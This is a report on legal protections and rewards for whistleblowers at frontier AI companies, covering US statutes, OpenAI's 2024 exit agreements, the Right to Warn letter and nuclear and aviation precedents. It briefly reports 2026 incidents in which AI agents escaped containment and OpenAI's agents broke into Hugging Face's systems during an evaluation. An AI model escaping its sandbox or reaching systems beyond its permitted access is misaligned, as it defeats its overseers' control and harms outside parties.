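# Whistleblower protection and rewards for employees of AI developers

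## Why AI companies' employees matter as witnesses, and how whistleblower law works

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a prosecutor. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for such reports, and a few also provide financial rewards for whistleblowers. Legislators wrote most of these laws for older industries, including railways, nuclear power and finance. Since 2024, lawmakers, companies and employees have argued over how far the law protects, or should protect, people who work for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

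### What insiders know first

Before a developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and managers decide what to do about the results. Outsiders see only what the company publishes or must file by law, which can be very little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, drew on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers for openness. The average score was 47% for information about a model's risks and 31% for information about measures against them. According to the report, outsiders also could not tell whether leading developers used some basic security practices, such as access controls and the detection of insider threats. The scores predate the newer disclosure laws.

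Employees are also the first to read the logs that can explain a security lapse. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced that AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. In one case, in July, OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By October, OpenAI and other firms were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The victim of a break-in may notice it without help, but the evidence of how a model came to attempt it, and how often it had tried before, is in the developer's own logs.

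Governments can learn about AI risks without whistleblowers, through safety tests, outside audits and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not made these compulsory, and that often only the people who built a model know enough to spot its dangers. They also expect insiders to stay useful if regulation improves. Securities trading is closely regulated and well understood, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices it, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Insiders may still stay silent. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) gives two reasons, loyalty to the organisation and fear of retaliation.

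### Employment at will, and the exceptions to it

The fear has a legal basis. The default rule in every US state except Montana is employment at will, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids that reason. An engineer fired for warning about a dangerous model therefore has no claim unless she can point to a rule, such as a whistleblower law, that makes firing her for that reason unlawful. Each whistleblower law has to settle who is covered, what they may report and to whom, which acts count as retaliation, what each side must prove, and what the employee gets if she wins.

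Whistleblower laws often cover only employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns against copying that limit for AI, because contractors and outside testers are also well placed to discover risks. Ganz and Koch's guide for legislators, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), notes that some laws also do not clearly protect reports made as part of normal duties. An employer can then argue that a safety tester who raised an alarm was merely doing her job and so is not protected.

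A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its content, who makes it and who receives it. Under the usual test, reasonable belief, the report can be wrong as long as a sensible person with the same knowledge and expertise could have believed it. A tester who reports falsified results keeps her protection if the cause turns out to be a software bug she could not have seen. She may lose it if she passes on a rumour she could easily have checked. Some rules are stricter. For example, a truck driver who refuses to drive because the trip would break a safety regulation must be correct about the regulation, according to the investigators' manual of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints for the US Labor Department.

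Whistleblowers can report internally, for example to a supervisor or a company hotline, or externally, for example to a regulator or a member of Congress. In 2026, New York's attorney general opened a confidential portal for AI workers, described in Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Going to the press is much riskier. U.S. law rarely protects public disclosure, and employees of AI companies cannot safely count on such protection. Ganz and Koch slightly overstate the point when they call it unprecedented in the United States, because a 1980 statute in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) shields school employees who tell the public about asbestos.

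Retaliation includes more than dismissal. OSHA's test is whether the employer's act could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting, and its examples include demotion, threats, blacklisting, a transfer to duller work and reporting the employee to the immigration authorities. The last example matters in the AI industry because it has many foreign staff, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

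The outcome of a retaliation case depends heavily on the standard of proof. Suppose a manager who was already annoyed by an employee's lateness fires her after she reports a safety problem. Under the strictest standard, "but-for" causation, she must show that she would have kept her job if she had stayed silent. Under the contributing-factor standard, which applies to many of the federal laws that OSHA enforces, she only has to show that the report played some part in the firing. The employer can still win, but only by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. OSHA interprets this to mean that the employer's claim must be highly probable or reasonably certain, which is a higher bar than more likely than not.

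### One claim, from report to judgment

Lena, a hypothetical employee, tests models at a publicly traded AI company. She finds that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. A few weeks later, she reads in the company's report to investors that the model passed all its security tests. She writes to her supervisor that this statement is false. Two months later, the company dismisses her, citing a reorganisation.

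Lena can use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. She has 180 days to file a complaint with OSHA. The agency first checks that she has alleged that she made a protected report, that the company knew or suspected it, that the company then harmed her, and that her report helped cause the harm. If she has, OSHA sends the company the complaint with her name on it, which ends any anonymity she had. The company responds with a "position statement", Lena rebuts it, and an investigator interviews witnesses. The investigator looks for signs that the report led to the dismissal, such as a short gap between the two or a company explanation that keeps changing. The executive who signed the dismissal need not have known about Lena's message if the supervisor who recommended her removal knew and acted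 because of it.

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe her, it issues findings in her favour, and either side can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge. Delay is likely. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the programme had 114 full-time staff in 2025, down from 145 in 2023, and received 3,352 new complaints in 2025, or about 29 per staff member. If 180 days pass without a final decision, Lena may take the case to a federal court and a jury.

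There she must show that her message was, more likely than not, a contributing factor. Say she produces an email in which her supervisor calls her disloyal for writing the message. The company produces its reorganisation plan, but the plan was written after her message and she is the only tester named in it. The jury finds for her, and the court can order the company to reinstate her, with back pay, interest and her legal costs.

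Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, brought a real claim under the same statute. He had told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him in 2012, about two months later by his account. The bank said the firing was part of cost cuts. A jury awarded him $903,300, but the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Hostility is one way to prove that a report contributed to a dismissal, but an employee can win without it, according to the syllabus in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

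The Second Circuit threw out the jury's verdict for Murray again in February 2025. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the appeals court held that the report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal, and Murray lost both his award and the $1.77 million he had been awarded in legal fees. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, identified eight other circuits that use the broader wording, which also appears in OSHA's manual. The Supreme Court, which had earlier ruled in his favor, declined to hear him in November 2025, leaving him with no award thirteen years after his dismissal.

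### Some sixty statutes, and a gap between dangerous and illegal

Lena had a claim because her employer was listed and had misled investors. If the company were privately held and had kept quiet about the tests, Sarbanes-Oxley would not help her, although the model would be just as dangerous. American whistleblower law has many such arbitrary limits. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, counts some 60 federal statutes, each covering a particular industry or type of offence, such as meat safety, airlines, tax evasion or securities. No federal statute covers private employees in general. OSHA's caseload gives an idea of where the protection is concentrated. Of the 3,649 retaliation cases it completed in the 2023 fiscal year, 2,688 came under the workplace safety act, 333 under the trucking act and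 114 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

State law provides some protection. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has a general statute (Labor Code section 1102.5) that protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, whether inside the company or to a government agency. The statute is strong, but its requirement of a violation suits AI poorly. LawAI's guide gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Unless a law or regulation forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who alerts the government. Even if the release broke the company's own published safety policy, the tester may still be unprotected, since, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, breaking such a policy may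 be legal.

The reasonable-belief standard narrows this gap only a little, because an employee who may be wrong about whether her employer broke the law still needs to have in mind some law it could have broken. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter signed by current and former AI company employees, also complained that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

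Lawyers disagree about how much protection this leaves an AI employee. Kohn points to the public-policy exception, a rule that courts in about 45 states have developed against dismissals that offend an established public interest. He thinks it should cover a valid concern about a catastrophe even where no one has broken a law. LawAI is more doubtful, because the result depends so much on how a particular court reads the facts that even a good lawyer often cannot predict it. LawAI's point seems more important for someone deciding whether to risk a career, because a defence that might exist offers little reassurance before a dismissal, even if it is some comfort afterwards.

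Trade secret law has the same gap. Employees who reveal trade secrets can be sued and even prosecuted. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives immunity to those who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So the tester in LawAI's example could lose her job and not be covered by this immunity either. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information, is a further threat, even where a court might eventually refuse to enforce it.

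One remedy is to make the dangerous conduct illegal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, notes that ordinary whistleblower protections would apply once regulation specified forbidden acts. This works only for dangers that regulators can foresee. The other remedy is to protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Illinois already protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and federal employees and contractors have similar protection. That wording was not written with AI in mind, and a "specific" danger is hard to show when experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might come. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore discusses a looser test, based on whether the employee reasonably believes that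 the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Employers have a fair objection to a law that shields every disclosure about a frontier model. A company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and a public warning might teach criminals what the model can do. LawAI proposes protecting a wide range of reports but restricting who may receive them, for instance to a single government office able to keep secrets. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger, as would a federal bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described that bill in November as still pending.

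### When it makes sense to report

Laws act on a decision that someone makes beforehand, usually alone and with poor information. A simple model helps to sort out what each measure does. An insider reports when

*p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the report helps, *V* is how much that would matter to the insider, *R* is any expected reward, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is the loss retaliation would cause. In dollars, *V* is the most the insider would pay to see the danger fixed.

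The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose *p* is 10%, *V* is $2 million, *R* is zero, *q* is 40% and *L* is $1 million. The left side is then $200,000 and the right side is $400,000, so the insider keeps quiet. Each row of the table changes one thing from that starting point.

| Measure | What changes | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $200,000 | $400,000 | Silence |
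| Protection that reliably restores 60% of the loss | *L* falls to $400,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 | Report |
| The same protection, with a one-in-three chance of winning | *L* falls to $800,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 | Silence |
| Anonymity | *q* falls to 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Report |
| A 5% chance of a $5 million reward | *R* rises to $250,000 | $450,000 | $400,000 | Report |
| A competent recipient | *p* rises to 25% | $500,000 | $400,000 | Report |

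The two rows on protection differ only in the odds of winning, which is why Murray's thirteen years matter even to people who have never heard of him. AI staff also have unusually large losses at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. Existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity, although courts will probably count it. A strong law should also lower *q*, since an employer that expects to lose in court has a reason not to retaliate. Ganz and Koch doubt that this works on the largest developers, which can budget for the payout.

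Employees may get more protection from their scarcity. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay, argues that good AI researchers are so hard to replace that companies are already reluctant to fire dozens of them at once. A lone employee has less leverage, and OpenAI parted with three safety researchers that October over what it called mishandling of sensitive information.

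Anonymity is easy to provide but easily lost in small teams. OSHA's manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which the employer can easily trace to the lathe's only operator. Similarly, only four people may know the result of a given safety test. An anonymous report is also harder to follow up, so *p* may drop along with *q*.

The recipient may well be the most neglected term. Ganz and Koch call the expectation that nothing will happen the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, though they offer no figures for that ranking. The expectation can form from cases like one described in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025). In 2024, a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that an image generator was producing violent content alongside images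 of children. Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes. A colleague who watched that would put *p* close to zero, and if *p* is zero, how much the danger matters to her has no effect on her decision.

The model leaves out loyalty to colleagues, which belongs on the right-hand side and which no statute can compensate for. It also treats the terms as independent, though several move together. If the reward is a share of a penalty, the agency must investigate and win before anything is paid, so a weak recipient lowers both *R* and *p*. Where the danger is lawful, there is no penalty to share, and often no court would restore any of the loss. The first row of the table then describes the tester in LawAI's biological weapons example, who has only her own *V* to set against the risk.

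## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested equity (the shares or share-like units they had already earned) if they refused. This pressured former employees to stay quiet, though they should otherwise find it easiest to talk about what they saw because the company can no longer fire them.

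### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024 and published many of the documents five days later. The exit process began with a letter that required anyone who held vested units to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them.

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade former employees from criticising the company, even with public information. According to Piper's first article, as quoted by Futurism, former employees broke the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed, and could then lose their equity just as if they had never signed. People who had signed therefore could not warn colleagues who left after them, which helps explain how a provision dating from 2019 stayed out of the news for five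 years.

A contract normally requires each side to offer the other something of value. In its exit agreements, OpenAI offered departing employees nothing new, because it only let them keep equity they had already earned.

OpenAI also hurried departing employees. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, despite the 60 days in the letter. One employee asked for another week, but a representative insisted on the original deadline. A second asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

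Most people signed. When one person declined and sought legal advice, OpenAI made a different threat, that he would not be able to sell his units. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former employees sell. Someone shut out of every tender offer may own units worth millions on paper but be unable to sell them. The company could make that threat and still truthfully state that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

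The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity supported both threats. They gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. A whistleblower who had no plan to resign could therefore have lost her vested equity along with her job if the company fired her for reporting.

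Technology companies commonly use non-disclosure agreements, but they do not usually make vested equity depend on silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to take back such equity "egregious and unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. He came to believe the company was moving recklessly. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to spend more time and resources on safety. By his account in a New York Times article that NZ Herald carried, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

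He put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put it at nearly $2 million.

A clause that puts this much money at risk is a strong deterrent. In the model *p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *L*, his *L* was at least $1.7 million and his *R* was zero. If he was certain to lose the equity and thought his criticism had a one-in-ten chance of helping, refusing made sense only if he valued the result at more than $17 million, far more money than he had. Perhaps he thought his chances were higher, or doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat. He may also have valued the freedom to speak for its own sake, which the model does not include.

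Although he refused the non-disparagement clause, he was still bound by confidentiality agreements, as TIME noted later that year. He could call the company reckless, but he risked a lawsuit if he used its confidential documents to prove it.

### How OpenAI backed down

The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

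Piper's second article made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the clauses. But when Vox asked how they could have got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

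On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, except those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are the most likely to have had the bargaining power for such terms, so the exception may cover some of those who know most.

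The May announcement also left out tender offers. OpenAI told Piper only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not assure them that they could still sell if they criticised the company. In June, OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike in share sales.

The affair led people to ask about other developers. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that the company had begun removing the terms in June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. His statement suggests that OpenAI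 was not the only developer to use non-disparagement terms, though it may have been the only one to tie them to vested equity.

Equity can discourage criticism even without a non-disparagement clause, because an employee who holds equity loses money if their public warning lowers the company's value. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. OpenAI ended its six-month vesting wait for new staff in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The change made early resignation less costly for new employees, but it also gave them a stake in the share price from the start.

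Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might not treat an employee's loss of equity as retaliation, or might find the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. They suggest adding one sentence to federal law that names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. This would help with open threats like OpenAI's, but no statute can protect an employee from a fall in the share price caused by her own warning.

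### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, not action by a court or regulator. But a federal rule was aimed at such contracts, and on 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn asked the SEC to apply it. He wrote on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers who had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The Washington Post obtained his letter from a source in Congress and published a report about it on 13 July.

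SEC Rule 21F-17 is part of the whistleblower programme that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding, with an exception for some information that a lawyer holds about a client. Because the rule applies to any "person", it covers private companies too.

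The complaint itself is confidential. A press release from Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists the alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reports to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
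- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves broke the rules
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers

The consent requirement may be the most damaging of these terms, because an employee who must ask permission to report has to identify herself to the company first. The waiver leaves her free to report but removes the payment that might have made the risk worthwhile.

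Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and to fine it for the improper agreements. A month later, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised contracts, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and every request that an employee had made for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The answer to the last question would show whether OpenAI had ever applied the consent requirement. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by the Press Herald (2024) replied that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency.

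No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements has become public. The SEC generally investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so the absence of a public penalty does not mean that it cleared the company.

The SEC's treatment of other companies suggests that the complaint was serious. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. In September 2024 the SEC charged seven public companies at once. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*, the agency has brought such cases even without evidence that a company had enforced the clause or that it had kept anyone quiet.

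The case closest to the OpenAI complaint, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, came in May 2026. Foot Locker had asked departing staff to waive SEC whistleblower awards, and according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), about 148 people signed its separation agreements between 2020 and 2024. The company removed the waiver before SEC staff contacted it but still paid $148,000, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains. If OpenAI's contracts contained the waiver that Kohn alleges, its changes to them in May 2024 would not by themselves have been a defence.

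The penalty in that case came to about $1,000 for each person who signed, which is unlikely to deter a large developer. Even $18 million would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's $80 billion valuation in 2024. Because the companies have settled these cases, no court has ruled on whether an unenforced clause counts as an "action to impede".

Still, the rule has an advantage over most whistleblower law, because the SEC can act on the contract alone, before any employee has taken a risk. That matters because sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, as employees do not know that they are. Sayidali and colleagues cite this finding from a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The pending federal AI bill would void such waivers, but only the SEC rule makes it an offence to impose them.

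The rule's weakness for AI is that it protects only communication about securities violations. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous is covered only if the danger also relates to something like a false statement to investors.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, a month before Kohn wrote to the SEC, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the New York Times that they feared retaliation.

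OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, that "rigorous debate is crucial", and that employees could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

Some readers thought the accusations lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the Times. He had said that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed the version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft disputed this at the time. Platformer also suggested that the signatories gave few details because their agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a witness is forbidden to give details or has none to give.

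The signatories asked developers for four commitments, and the record since then is uneven.

The letter's signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish it. OpenAI has largely done this, except where the agreements were mutual, and Anthropic made a similar change, both by announcement. OpenAI also pledged in a letter to senators not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but it could abandon that pledge more easily than a statutory duty.

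They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. This has happened only in part. OpenAI's hotline existed before the letter, and employees have to trust the company's word that it is anonymous. New York's portal for AI workers has since added a route to one regulator. Companies have also published reporting policies of varying quality.

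The Right to Warn letter also called for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public, the board and regulators, provided they protected trade secrets. OpenAI's stated policy covers reports to government agencies. The non-disparagement clause no longer stops former staff from criticising the company in public. It is harder to judge whether current staff feel able to do so, and the dismissals of 2026 give them reason for caution.

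The signatories' most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, but they wanted employees to remain free to go public until then. This would give companies a reason to build a good process, since having one would reduce the risk of leaks.

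No major developer appears to have made the promise the letter's signatories wanted, and the reluctance is understandable. The letter did not settle who decides that a process has failed. An employee could decide it had failed simply because managers had listened to her and disagreed. The information she disclosed might also help a competitor or a criminal, and the company could not take it back. Two months before the letter, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Under the promise the signatories wanted, whether a company could dismiss someone for such a leak would have depended mainly on the reason for it.

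### Whether existing law already covers the feared risks

The signatories wanted protection for warnings about risks that no law yet covered. Kohn replied that the public-policy exception already protects such warnings in most states.

That reply does not help with the exit agreements, because the exception is mainly a remedy for people whom a company has dismissed. Kokotajlo resigned and stood to lose equity. The exception is also narrower in California than Kohn suggests. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), the state's supreme court required the public policy to rest on a constitutional or statutory provision. An employee does not have to prove that her company violated the provision, but she does have to identify one, which may be difficult if legislators have not addressed the risk.

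Federal law offered even less protection in 2024. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that an AI employee would have little protection unless her concern fit an existing category such as securities fraud. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, considered staff at private companies especially vulnerable. She doubted that Congress would act soon and proposed that companies commit by contract not to retaliate, as part of a professional code like those of doctors and engineers. Such a contract would protect employees better than a policy on a website because they could sue over it.

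In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body, and they conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. If she had worked in California and OpenAI had fired her, her lawyer could have argued that statutes against computer intrusion express a public policy against allowing intrusions like this one. The company could have answered that no intrusion had occurred when she made her report, and that evaluations exist to find such problems. California's new frontier AI law might have helped her, but only if the danger she saw met the law's definition of catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one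 company could easily cause less harm than that.

The signatories were therefore right about the main gap in protection, although they overstated it a little. Some dangerous conduct is also illegal, and some state courts would protect employees who warn about dangerous conduct that is legal.

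## Nuclear power and aviation: protection without a reward

Dangerous conduct is much more likely to be illegal in nuclear power and aviation than in AI, because specialised regulators have spent decades writing safety rules. A worker who sees a hazard can often name a rule it breaks. Congress has protected workers in both industries against retaliation but has not provided rewards for reporting. In the model *p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *L*, their *R* is zero, so the law has to make retaliation less likely or less harmful, or make reports more likely to help.

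### Section 211 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant tells her supervisor that colleagues have signed for inspections they never carried out, and the plant fires her. The Labor Department decides whether the firing was retaliation, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, decides whether the plant is safe.

Her retaliation claim rests on section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The section, as reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, covers employees of licence holders, licence applicants and their contractors, and NRC staff. It protects them if they report an alleged violation of nuclear safety law to their employer, testify about one, or refuse to take part in one after telling their employer why it is illegal. An employee who deliberately causes a violation without being told to do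 so loses this protection.

Her complaint works much like one under Sarbanes-Oxley, with the same 180-day filing deadline, the same contributing-factor standard and similar remedies. On paper the process is fast, since the Labor Department has 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order. If it has not reached a final decision after a year, she can take the case to federal court.

Section 211 also keeps the safety question separate from the employment dispute. The Labor Department might reject the technician's claim because the plant really fired her for stealing tools, but the inspections she reported could still be fake. The law therefore forbids the NRC to treat that rejection as evidence that no serious hazard exists, or to delay dealing with a hazard while the retaliation case is pending.

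The NRC received 261 safety allegations in 2024, most containing one to three separate concerns, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Over five years, it substantiated an average of 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel plants and hospitals.

The NRC also investigates retaliation, because it can penalise a company or an individual manager and refer a case for prosecution, while the Labor Department's job is to compensate the worker. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists 23 new retaliation investigations, up from 11 in 2021. That is still just over half the pre-pandemic average of 40 a year, according to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The commentary adds that the NRC's investigators no longer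 publish how many allegations they substantiate, so outsiders cannot tell whether plants are retaliating less or workers are complaining less.

The NRC also restricts employers' contracts. Its rule for companies that transport radioactive material, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection*, bans any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage a worker from giving the NRC information about potential violations. The consent requirement that Stephen Kohn alleged in OpenAI's contracts would be unlawful under such a rule. The SEC's similar rule covers only communications about securities law, whereas the NRC's covers safety.

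### What inspectors found at Saint Lucie

The NRC watches for a "chilled work environment", in which several people believe that managers discourage them from raising safety concerns. One warning sign is a jump in workers going to the regulator instead of their boss. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. The median for an operating site in 2024 was 3.

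Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff there felt free to speak, although most were hesitant to use the company's programme for employee concerns. A specialist in safety culture separately interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. Senior managers' behaviour had left most operators there unwilling to raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command. The company took corrective action, and a follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems.

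Six of the concerns from Saint Lucie that year alleged retaliation. The NRC substantiated none of them, and a third of the people who raised them chose not to pursue them. The NRC found the plant's problem because it had the authority and expertise to interview a whole department. Someone who looked only at the six cases would have concluded that the plant had no problem.

### AIR21 and NASA's reporting system

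The main whistleblower law for aviation is known as AIR21, after the act that created it in 2000. Under OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers may not punish employees for telling their employer or the federal government about an alleged breach of any aviation safety rule, including every order, regulation and standard of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A Boeing mechanic who reports a missing bolt does not have to show that the aircraft will crash if she can point to the standard that requires the bolt.

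AIR21 uses the same standard of proof as section 211 but sets different deadlines. The employee has only 90 days to complain, and OSHA has 60 days to investigate. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe her, it orders the employer to reinstate her, and the order is supposed to stay in force while the employer contests it. Unlike section 211, AIR21 does not let her go to federal court if the Labor Department is slow.

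A separate system collects reports of mistakes, including the reporter's own. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

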